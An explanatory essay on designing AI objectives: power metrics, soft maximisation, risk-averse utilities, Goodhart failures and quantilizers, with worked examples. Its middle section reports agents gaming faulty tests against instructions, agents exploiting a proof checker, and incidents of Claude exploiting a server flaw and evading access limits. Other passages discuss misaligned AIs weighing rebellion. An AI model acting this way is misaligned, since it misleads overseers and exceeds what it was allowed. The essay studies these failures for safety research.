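A bounded score does not give a hard maximiser a reason to stop. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check raises its expected score by less than the one before, but still raises it. If using resources has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected score, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring resources for further checks.

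The objection therefore depends on whether pursuing certainty lowers the agent's score. In Heitzig and Potham's design, it does when the agent takes resources people could have used, which limits how much the agent takes. But the design doesn't limit harm that leaves people's measured options unchanged, such as animal suffering.

Suppose a plan leaves one person with 3 bits if it works and none if it fails, and a more drastic version raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, and looking only one step ahead, the drastic version lowers the expected penalty from 0.134 to 0.126. A hard maximiser chooses it regardless of any side effects the metric leaves out. Heitzig and Potham's soft agent, with β = 5, is only about 1.35 times as likely to choose the drastic version as the original.

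This restraint disappears when more power is at stake. If success means 10 bits, the expected penalty falls from 0.0110 to 0.0020. Because the soft-choice rule depends on the ratio between penalties, the soft agent now favours the drastic version by about 5,000 to 1. Although the reward has a ceiling, small improvements near it still strongly affect the soft agent's choices.

### Risk-averse AIs

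*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to approximate the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's own wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. Utility rises quickly at first and levels off at 1. Apart from constants, Heitzig and Potham use the same curve for people's bits. The curve also has the property they derived from delay: adding the same amount to every outcome never changes a choice, so the AI does not take bigger risks as it gets richer.

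The purpose is to make misaligned AIs cheap to pay off. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe, and that there is a 51 per cent chance humans will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If α = 0.01, an offer of about $394 is enough. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the offer must be about $3.94 million. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would want about half the universe even if it fully trusted the promise.

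Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the AI would rather steal $10 with near-certainty than work for a larger but less certain payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites initial experiments on language models in which risk aversion learned on small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones.

Such an AI still maximises expected utility. Its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice between gambles, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look good to it. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore predicts that a sophisticated AI would have little reason to abandon these preferences. A reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, which published the proposal, contrasted it with the quantilizer on this point and added that nobody yet knows how to train a quantilizer.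 Because a risk-averse AI is a hard maximiser of a bounded utility function, comparing it with an AI that uses the power metric would help show what the metric adds beyond its bounds.

It also has the same weakness near certainty. If an AI puts its chance of a successful rebellion at 99.9 per cent and its chance of being paid at 99 per cent, no payment is large enough to stop it from rebelling. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this limit and relies on earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their misalignment or do safety research in exchange for pay.

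Diminishing marginal utility, which another reader in the same discussion suggested as a safeguard, cannot by itself stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it has done its task. The checks in Bostrom's example already bring steeply diminishing returns, and once an AI is rich enough that further wealth hardly matters to it, it loses almost no utility by spending that wealth on more checks.

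The two proposals treat very bad outcomes differently. The utility function 1 − e^(−αw) has a ceiling but no floor, so very bad outcomes can dominate the AI's choices. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an AI with this attitude towards human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. Heitzig and Potham's proposal has a floor, which prevents one enormous negative number from outweighing everything else.

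### Computing and inspecting the total

With ρ = 1, the agent can calculate the objective in stages, because the expected total penalty from a state equals the present penalty plus γ_r times the average total from the states that may follow. In a small world, the agent can start at the final states and work backwards. This method fails for any other ρ. With ρ = 2, for example, the agent must average the square of a sum, and because (a + b)² contains the cross term 2ab, the values of L in the next states no longer determine its value in the present one. A designer who wants more aversion to uncertainty than ρ = 1 provides therefore cannot use this method.

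In larger worlds, the agent can estimate sums and averages from samples of goals, people and futures. But sampling people is risky because the least powerful contribute most to the penalty. If 1,000 people have 10 bits of power each and one person has none, that person accounts for about half the penalty. A random sample of 100 people would miss that person nine times out of ten.

Separate terms also let an engineer see whose power an action is expected to reduce, by how many bits, and through which goals, whereas a single learned score would show only which action ranked higher.

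### Trade-offs fixed in advance

A designer has to set ξ, η, γ_r and ρ before knowing which conflicts the agent will face. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in general to combining several objectives into one number, partly because a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose an agent can give two people 3 and 0 bits, 0 and 3 bits, or 1.4 bits each. No weighted sum of their bits ranks the even option first. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this problem, because with ξ = 1 it gives the even option a penalty of 0.76 and each of the others a penalty of 1.125.

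The other objection from Vamplew and colleagues is harder to answer. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people change their minds about the trade-off, while an agent trained on one combined number has to relearn. Heitzig and Potham keep a separate power value for each person, but each value depends on how the agent will behave. Changing ξ changes that behaviour, which makes the old values out of date.

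The order of the steps is a moral choice too. Suppose one of two people has 2 bits of power and the other has none. In one future they swap places halfway through, and in the other the powerless person stays powerless. If the agent combines people at each moment before adding up over time, every moment has the same penalty in both futures, so the agent is indifferent between taking turns and permanent inequality, whatever the values of ξ and η. Heitzig and Potham also describe the reverse order, in which the agent works out each person's lifetime power before combining people. With ξ = 2, η = 1 and no discounting, the penalty is then 3.125 for taking turns and 4.25 for permanent inequality.

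They nonetheless combine across people before combining over time, mainly for practical reasons. This order gives a measure of humanity's present power, which designers can compare between generations or use as a constraint. It also gives the agent a reward at each step, so standard learning methods apply. Economists who study growth and climate usually combine across people first as well, whereas welfare philosophers more often start by combining over each person's lifetime.

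The hardest question is who belongs in the sum. One axiom for P requires that adding a person of unlimited power changes nothing, so leaving someone out has the same effect as making them all-powerful. If a person who dies drops out of the sum, their penalty disappears and the agent counts the death as an improvement. The designer therefore has to keep the dead in the sum with zero power. Births cause a similar problem, since every new person with finite power adds a penalty.

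The same problem arises over time. With γ_r = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1, one person with 3 bits adds a penalty of ⅛ per step, or 12.5 in total. If the world ends at the next step and the calculation stops there, the total is only about 1.1, so ending the world scores better. The model therefore has to continue after the world ends, with the person at 0 bits, which raises the total to about 99. Heitzig and Potham treat the robot's destruction this way in their button example, where the destroyed state repeats forever.

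They mention population ethics as an open problem, and it may have no clean solution. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people reject. One of these is that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many happy ones. If power stands in for happiness, P leads to this conclusion. With ξ = 1, adding 1,025 people with 10 bits each counts as worse than adding one person with no choice.

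Eckersley notes that such theorems still apply to a soft minimum, a formula that gives priority to whichever value is lowest. P is a soft minimum. He proposes objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or express uncertainty about which is better. When its objective does not settle a choice, the agent would need another rule, such as asking a human, doing nothing or choosing at random.

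## Deciding whether to stop short of full maximisation

Once a score covers people, time and uncertainty, a designer could have the agent always take the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham decided against this, even though they built their metric to protect people. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Every metric leaves out something that people value.
2. The agent's world model contains errors.
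3. An agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find actions whose scores are too high because of such an omission or error.

If all three hold, the best-looking action deserves some suspicion, and an agent that doesn't always take it may do less harm.

The first premise is the least controversial. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts. People who draft contracts can't put everything they intend into enforceable terms, and AI designers face similar limits when they write a reward function. Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss subtle aspects of power. For example, they have not yet studied one person's ability to affect how much power other people have.

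Errors in the world model are also hard to avoid, partly because a prediction can change the outcome. If an agent announces that a road will be jammed, drivers may stay away and leave it empty.

Arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose an agent compares equally good plans, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one bit. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will look about 1.5 bits better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is about 3.2 bits. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes a real case, in which researchers trained a language model to write summaries that a second model, the reward model, would rate highly. Because there are so many possible summaries, training found some rather bad ones that the reward model overrated.

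In 2025 Heitzig and Potham also gave a reason for soft maximisation that is unrelated to omissions. A soft agent sometimes tries actions that its world model underrates, and can improve the model by seeing what happens.

### What happens to the things a metric omits

Heitzig and Potham cite a theoretical result from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) about metrics that omit things people value. The paper imagines a robot that changes a world with several attributes that people value, but the robot's metric counts only some of them. All attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps going until its metric is as high as the resources allow.

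They prove that if this world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the robot could get a higher score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either uses twice as many resources as the one before. The true value is x + y, but the metric counts only happiness. The table shows a robot that starts with 3 units of each and gives up beauty only when it has to in order to increase happiness.

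| Happiness (the metric) | Beauty (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the robot uses spare resources, and everyone gains. After that, each increase in happiness reduces beauty by more than the last, and the final quarter-unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units. If the robot had stopped with happiness at 4, which is 94 per cent of the maximum, people would have been no worse off than at the start.

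Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further, showing that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete metric eventually pushes the true value below any given level. One condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If beauty could drop to −100, the robot would let that happen to gain an extra 0.07 units of happiness. The other condition is that, for any given level, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or brings the true value below that level.

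Neth points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee a loss compared with the starting point. A robot that starts with 2 units of each attribute also ends at 4.25, slightly above the 4 it began with. The theorem also excludes any true value that has a floor, although omissions can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth therefore proposes a different condition: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the metric then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition depends only on how worlds rank, so putting the true value on a bounded scale makes no difference. Bounding the metric doesn't help either, as long as more of what it counts still gives a higher score.

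A metric can also do damage through what it includes. Power is mostly useful as a means to other things, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows what can go wrong when a reward function rewards a means. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the agent can also collect an average of M/20 by remaining at a stepping stone on the way, it earns more by never finishing. The hovering copilot in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander study behaved much like this. An agent that rewards itself for people's options might discourage choices that use up options, such as selling a house or having a child.

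None of this proves that softening works. The theorems assume complete optimisation, so they don't apply to a soft agent, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend other remedies. Neth's example suggests what softening might achieve. Suppose an agent chooses between four plans that end with happiness at 3, 3.32, 4 or 4.25, each with as much beauty as the resources then allow. If it treats happiness as a score in bits and follows Heitzig and Potham's rule, the average true value is 4.25 for a hard maximiser, 4.84 at β = 5, 5.58 at β = 1 and 5.87 for purely random choice. Softening recovers much of the loss, but every version does worse than leaving the world unchanged, at a true value of 6. The result also depends on the list of plans: if the list contained eleven versions of the most extreme plan instead of one, random choice would average 4.71.

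### Four ways a metric can fail

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four versions, and soft maximisation helps with only some of them.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a score is the true value plus a random error, the top-scoring action has probably benefited from a lucky error. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed around 0 with the same spread, an action that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The higher-scoring action is still better in expectation, so an agent that sometimes takes the other one loses value. The agent can correct for the noise by using Bayesian statistics to discount the scores, but the calculation is often too hard, and it is reliable only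 if the agent's assumptions allow for the way the world is.

*Causal* failure happens when the metric and the true value are normally correlated, but raising the metric doesn't raise the true value. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but an agent can't make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Carrying one less often doesn't help either, so the agent needs a better model of what causes what.

Softness is most useful against *extremal* failure, where the metric tracks the true value for ordinary actions but not for extreme ones. The quantilizer, designed for this case, samples from the top fraction f of a trusted base distribution. If scores across that distribution are too high by at most c on average, the quantilizer overestimates its actions by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1 bits, this limit is 1 bit for the top tenth and 10 bits for the top hundredth. Demski and Garrabrant caution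 that shrinking f will seem to improve results while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Heitzig and Potham's rule has no trusted distribution, so even at β = 0 their agent avoids extreme actions only if these are rare among the available ones.

In *adversarial* failure, someone deliberately manipulates the metric. They could, for instance, list the eight chairs as separate goals to give them their 3-bit lead over the doctor. With ξ = η = 1 and β = 5, the soft agent would then favour the chairs by 32,768 to 1. Softness is more likely to help when the agent's own search finds a plan that exploits the metric as an adversary would. A large enough space of plans is bound to contain such plans, and a weaker search is less likely to select them.

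These failures appear roughly in the order given here as optimisation gets stronger. A metric that holds up in tests with a weak agent may therefore still fail in the later ways when a strong agent optimises it.

### Agents that exploit flawed tests

Capable agents already exploit flawed objectives. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could report the fault or submit correct code anyway, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

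When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The cause was that only the teams had been told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without being told. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

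Maximisation does not seem to explain the cheating in these experiments. Only cheating could pass the faulty test, so an agent that fully maximised its test score would always have cheated, but 93 per cent of the lone agents did not. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so no training during the experiments pushed the agents towards higher scores. Vaid's explanation is that the record gave agents both permission to cheat and a working method. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so differences in training may greatly affect whether agents cheat.

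These results weaken the case for quantilizers. A designer might use the behaviour of other agents as the base distribution, on the assumption that typical behaviour is safe. In Vaid's teams, cheating quickly became typical, so an agent that sampled from the teams' behaviour would have cheated too.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case that looks more like a search finding a weak spot. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for a program to check. One of them noticed that the checker let agents redefine the symbols in a theorem, which could turn an unproven conjecture into something trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Even here, search explains only how one agent discovered the trick,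 which then spread mostly through the library.

Some exploits have also reached real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It found that in those earlier incidents the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except when they tried to abandon the task, and did not try to hide what they had done.

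One would expect this persistence from an agent that pursues its assigned objective too hard, but it is also consistent with an agent that misjudges which methods its instructions allow. A collection of incidents without a comparison group can't distinguish between these explanations. In an Alignment Newsletter discussion of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, one commenter objected more generally that expected-utility maximisation is a poor model of how AI systems behave by default.

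These cases support the premise that metrics have exploitable gaps and that capable agents find them. They are weak evidence for softening because nobody compared harder and softer optimisation in the same agent. Experiments that measure true value as optimisation increases are a better test.

### The case for full maximisation

If the metric and world model are correct, hard maximisation is still the best policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that better optimisation is justified when the objective is complete. Demski and Garrabrant note that none of the four failures would arise if a system directly optimised what people want.

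Soft maximisation also gives up some expected reward in every decision, whether or not the metric is wrong. With actions worth 3, 2 and 1 bits, an agent at β = 1 loses 0.57 bits per choice on average. At β = 5 it loses only 0.03 bits, but over a thousand such choices it has a 61 per cent chance of picking the worst action at least once. If that action is harmful and the metric correctly scores it lowest, a hard maximiser would never pick it.

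A designer might therefore do better to improve the metric. In Neth's example, the best possible world has a true value of 6.64, so maximising happiness alone loses about 2.4 units of value. Finding out what people really value and maximising that instead is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than those 2.4 units.

An explicit safety criterion can sacrifice even less value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the attributes that its metric omits. If the robot has to keep beauty at 3, it can still raise happiness to 3.58, for a true value of 6.58, even when it maximises fully. That is almost the best possible value, and none of the soft agents above came close to it. But the designer has to know that beauty matters and be able to measure it, and the argument for softness is mainly about omissions that nobody has noticed. Forbidding all change to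 the world would cover those too, but it would also stop the robot from doing anything useful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep revising the metric. At each stage, people choose the attributes that currently matter most to them, and the robot optimises those for a short time. This provably improves the true value if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to respond. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. People must also remain able to change its objective.

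Neth objects that people would have to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. A less demanding version is to let the agent optimise until things start getting worse, then stop it and look for a better metric. People would then only have to judge whether life is improving, but even that can be hard, and the damage may show up late. A designer who relies on revising the metric therefore also has to limit how much the agent can change before anyone notices.

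## Choosing a rule for soft choice

A designer who decides against hard maximisation still needs a rule that turns each plan's score into a probability of choosing it. Some rules use only the scores. Others start from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted person would choose each plan, and then make higher-scoring plans more likely.

To compare the rules, suppose an agent has five plans, A to E, which score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The scores of A to D are accurate, but E would be a disaster and its score is too high. A trusted person in the agent's position would choose A 30 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent, C 20 per cent, D 9.9 per cent and E 0.1 per cent. A hard maximiser ignores these probabilities and always chooses E.

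### Boltzmann choice and the power law

The most common rule without a base distribution is the *Boltzmann rule*:

P(a) = 2^(β × Q(a)) / Z

Here Q(a) is the expected score of plan a in bits. The agent gives each plan a weight of 2^(β × Q(a)), divides each weight by Z, the sum of all the weights, and draws a plan at random with the resulting probabilities. At β = 1 the weights in the example are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They add up to 31, so the agent chooses E with probability 16/31, or 52 per cent. At β = 5 the chance of E rises to 97 per cent.

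Many papers use e ≈ 2.718 in this formula instead of 2, which makes the same β about 1.44 times as strong. With e as the base and β = 1, the agent would choose E 64 per cent of the time. A designer who copies a value of β from another paper should check which base that paper uses.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham write their rule as a power law:

P(a) ∝ X(a)^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and X(a) is the total penalty that the agent expects after plan a. The formula is the Boltzmann rule applied to power in bits. A plan's score in bits is Q = −log₂ X, so X = 2^(−Q) and X^(−β) = 2^(β × Q). In the example, the penalties of the five plans are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16. At β = 1, the power law turns them into weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, as before.

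Heitzig and Potham chose this form because they wanted the policy to stay the same if a change in circumstances multiplied everyone's chances of attaining every goal by the same factor. If all these chances halve, then with ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, every penalty quadruples, every plan loses 2 bits, and the odds between plans do not change. Under a Boltzmann rule applied directly to the penalties, the odds would change. At β = 1, the odds of choosing a plan with a penalty of ¼ over one with a penalty of ½ would be 1.2 to 1, but they would rise to 2 to 1 after the penalties quadrupled. The 2026 paper adds that delaying all consequences equally also leaves the odds unchanged, so the agent still has a reason to avoid disempowering people in the far future.

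The soft rule also helps during training, because a small error in the scores changes its probabilities only slightly. A simpler rule, ε-greedy, takes the best-scoring action except in a small fraction ε of cases, when it picks any action at random. If two actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can switch an ε-greedy agent from almost always taking one to almost always taking the other. In Heitzig and Potham's design, people's power depends on what the robot will do, so such a jump would feed back into the scores.

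### The quantilizer

Taylor's quantilizer finds the top fraction q of the base distribution by adding up the plans' base probabilities, starting with the highest-scoring plan, until they reach q. Each plan that fits entirely within this top fraction gets its base probability divided by q. A plan that only partly fits gets the remaining probability, and the plans below it get none.

In the example, E and D have base probabilities of 0.1 and 9.9 per cent, so together they make up exactly the top tenth. With q = 0.1, the agent multiplies both by ten and chooses E 1 per cent of the time and D 99 per cent. With q = 0.25, only part of C's probability falls in the top quarter, and the agent chooses E 0.4 per cent of the time, D 39.6 per cent and C 60 per cent. At q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. At q = 0.001, the top slice contains only E, so the quantilizer always chooses E, as a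 hard maximiser would.

The main safety property is that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof. Plans above the slice's edge have exactly 1/q times their base probability, and plans below it have none, so only the plan at the edge needs checking. Let b be its base probability and t the combined base probability of the plans above it. The agent picks one of the plans above the edge with probability t/q, which leaves 1 − t/q = (q − t)/q for the plan at the edge. Since the slice ends at this plan, t + b is at least q, so q − t is at most b and the plan's probability is at most b/q.

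The 1/q limit on expected harm follows directly for any harm that is never negative, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. MIRI also reports that quantilizing is optimal among rules that keep expected harm within this limit. If no plan's probability may exceed 1/q times its base probability, the agent gets the highest expected score by giving the best plan as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until it has assigned all its probability, as a quantilizer does.

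### Reweighting a base distribution

Another way to use a base distribution is to multiply it by the Boltzmann weights:

P(a) = base(a) × 2^(β × Q(a)) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1 the five products in the example are 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.792 and 0.016, so the chance of E is 0.016/2.708, or 0.6 per cent. At β = 5 the chance of E is 23 per cent. The plain Boltzmann rule is the special case in which every plan has the same base probability.

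This rule is the ideal result of a standard method for training language models. Developers reward the model for text that people rate highly and penalise it for moving away from the original model. They measure how far it has moved with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log₂(P(a)/base(a)) over the agent's own choices. If an agent makes every plan it uses ten times as likely as the base distribution does, the divergence is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

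Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the reweighted distribution maximises this penalised reward. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base.

Call the reweighted distribution P\*. Its definition implies that Q(a) = (1/β) × (log₂(P\*(a)/base(a)) + log₂ Z). Putting this into the objective gives, for any distribution P,

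(1/β) × (log₂ Z − KL divergence of P from P\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best choice is therefore P = P\*. (Korbak and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, so a larger β in their paper means a choice closer to the base.)

Without the penalty, the best-scoring language model would produce only the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should produce varied text. They also describe a version for harms that designers can recognise, which gives every forbidden text a probability of zero and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. In the example, this filter would remove E only if somebody already knew that E was a disaster.

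Choosing a target distribution is a separate problem from training a network to match it. A designer can choose a safe distribution and still get an unsafe agent if the trained network fails to match it.

### How much the base distribution contributes

The table gives the probability of each plan, in per cent, and the average score that the agent expects.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average score (bits) |
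|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maximisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4.00 |
| Boltzmann or power law, β = 1 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 51.6 | 3.16 |
| Boltzmann or power law, β = 5 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 96.9 | 3.97 |
| Copying the base distribution | 30 | 40 | 20 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 3.01 |
| Base reweighting, β = 1 | 11.1 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 0.6 | 1.79 |
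| Base reweighting, β = 5 | <0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 71.9 | 23.2 | 3.18 |

Randomness alone gives little protection against an overrated plan. Even at β = 0, the Boltzmann agent chooses E 20 per cent of the time, which is 200 times as often as the trusted person. At β = 1, adding the base distribution cuts the chance of E from 52 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

The quantilizer's safety also depends on the base distribution. If each of the five plans had a base probability of 20 per cent, E would take up the entire top tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it every time.

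The two rules that use a base distribution respond differently to a large error. With β = 4, the reweighting agent has an average score of 3.00 bits, almost the same as the quantilizer's 3.01, but it chooses E 12 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the quantilizer. If the world model wrongly gives E 20 bits instead of 4, the quantilizer still chooses E 1 per cent of the time, because it uses only the ranking. The reweighting agent then chooses E 99.7 per cent of the time, even at β = 1.

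Limiting the range of the scores gives reweighting a similar guarantee. If the highest and lowest scores are R bits apart, no plan becomes more than 2^(β × R) times as likely as in the base distribution. For the original five plans, this limit is 16 at β = 1 but about a million at β = 5. Heitzig and Potham's score in bits has no upper limit, so a designer who relies on reweighting would have to cap it.

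### When the quantilizer's guarantee holds

The 1/q bound limits harm, but it does not show that a quantilizer does better than copying people. To examine this, Carey splits the true value of an action into a score that the agent can see and a hidden part that it cannot, which may be positive or negative. Carey assumes that the hidden value of the human demonstrators' actions is at least −k on average. This means the demonstrators may leave something out of the score, as long as their behaviour mostly takes it into account.

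Suppose that no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, while hidden harm has no limit. Carey proves that the quantilizer's average true value is then at least

average score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

The formula needs the last term because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the demonstrators' average. If demonstrators choose with equal probability between an action with a hidden value of +10 and one with a hidden value of −10, their average is 0, so k = 0. If the harmful action has the higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses it and gets −10. The formula gives the same loss, since 10 × (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 10.

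Under these conditions, no other rule has a better guarantee. Any rule that sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about how harmful that action is. Carey notes that agents that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to people therefore have no guarantee when actions vary continuously, because every single action then has a base probability of zero.

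The advantage disappears if the assumptions change. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, either hard maximisation or plain imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. In the two-action example, replacing 10 with a million leaves the demonstrators' average at zero but raises the quantilizer's loss to a million.

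Even where the guarantee holds, imitation can be the better choice. Suppose E's hidden harm is H bits and the other plans have none. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average true value of 3.01 − 0.01H, while imitation, which copies the base distribution, has an average of 1.10 − 0.001H. The quantilizer does better than imitation only if H is below about 212, and the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 does better only if H is below about 4. A designer who thinks the hidden harm could be thousands of times larger than the ordinary gains should therefore prefer imitation to both rules.

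### Three tests against imitation and optimisation

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each of which gave the agent a flawed score.

| Environment | What the designer wanted | What the agent's score measured | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, with a car between two hills | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
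| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Stay up and move forward | How far it leaned forward at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points only | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

People played 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey ranked the runs by the flawed score and trained each quantilizer to imitate the top fraction. An ordinary imitator learned from all the runs, and a reinforcement learning agent maximised the flawed score.

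The quantilizers beat the optimiser on true performance in all three environments, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The Hopper result also needs checking, because the paper's methods section lists only values of q between 0.125 and 0.5.

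The results also differ from what the theory would suggest. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, since the hidden part of the value can never be positive there, yet the quantilizers' clear success was in Hopper. Carey points to two sources of error not covered by the theorems. The agent sees only a sample of what people do, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. Shrinking q may make both worse, since the top hundredth of 380 pinball games is only about four games.

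These tests are evidence that quantilizing is better than maximising when the score is flawed. They are much weaker evidence that a designer who already has good demonstrations should do more than imitate them.

### Splitting one plan into many

Under the Boltzmann rule, the agent's chance of choosing E depends on how the world model divides behaviour into plans, even when the world itself is unchanged. Suppose the model lists ten versions of D that differ only in trivial details, such as which foot the robot moves first. At β = 1 each version has a weight of 8, and the chance of E falls from 52 to 16 per cent. If the model instead lists ten versions of E, the chance that the agent chooses one of them rises to 91 per cent.

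Rules with a base distribution avoid this problem. If a person chooses E 0.1 per cent of the time, ten versions of E share that 0.1 per cent, so the quantilizer's total chance of choosing any of them is still at most 1 per cent. The Boltzmann rule in effect uses the list of plans as its base distribution, although nobody chose the list for that purpose.

The same arithmetic can also make random choice safer. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* suggests that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. If the model listed 99 harmless plans that also scored 4 bits, the Boltzmann agent would choose E only about 1 per cent of the time. This protection requires many good plans that score as highly as the disastrous one. There may be few or none when an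 error raises a plan's score well above those of correctly scored plans.

### A maximiser with a few bits

A quantilizer resembles a hard maximiser that can output only a short message. In a long, fixed list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one plan in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so the position of the first such plan is usually not much larger than 1/q. Writing down that position takes roughly log₂(1/q) bits. A maximiser limited to a message of about this length can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer, by the maximiser's own score.

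The comparison also works in the other direction if the base distribution gives a plan with an n-bit description a probability of about 2^(−n). The best plan that can be described in n bits is then within roughly the top 2^(−n) of the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q near that value does at least as well as that plan.

Doubts about whether a short message makes a powerful maximiser safe also apply to quantilizers. The message has only 3.3 bits when q = 0.1, but it has 20 bits when q is one in a million, which may be enough to specify a dangerous plan.

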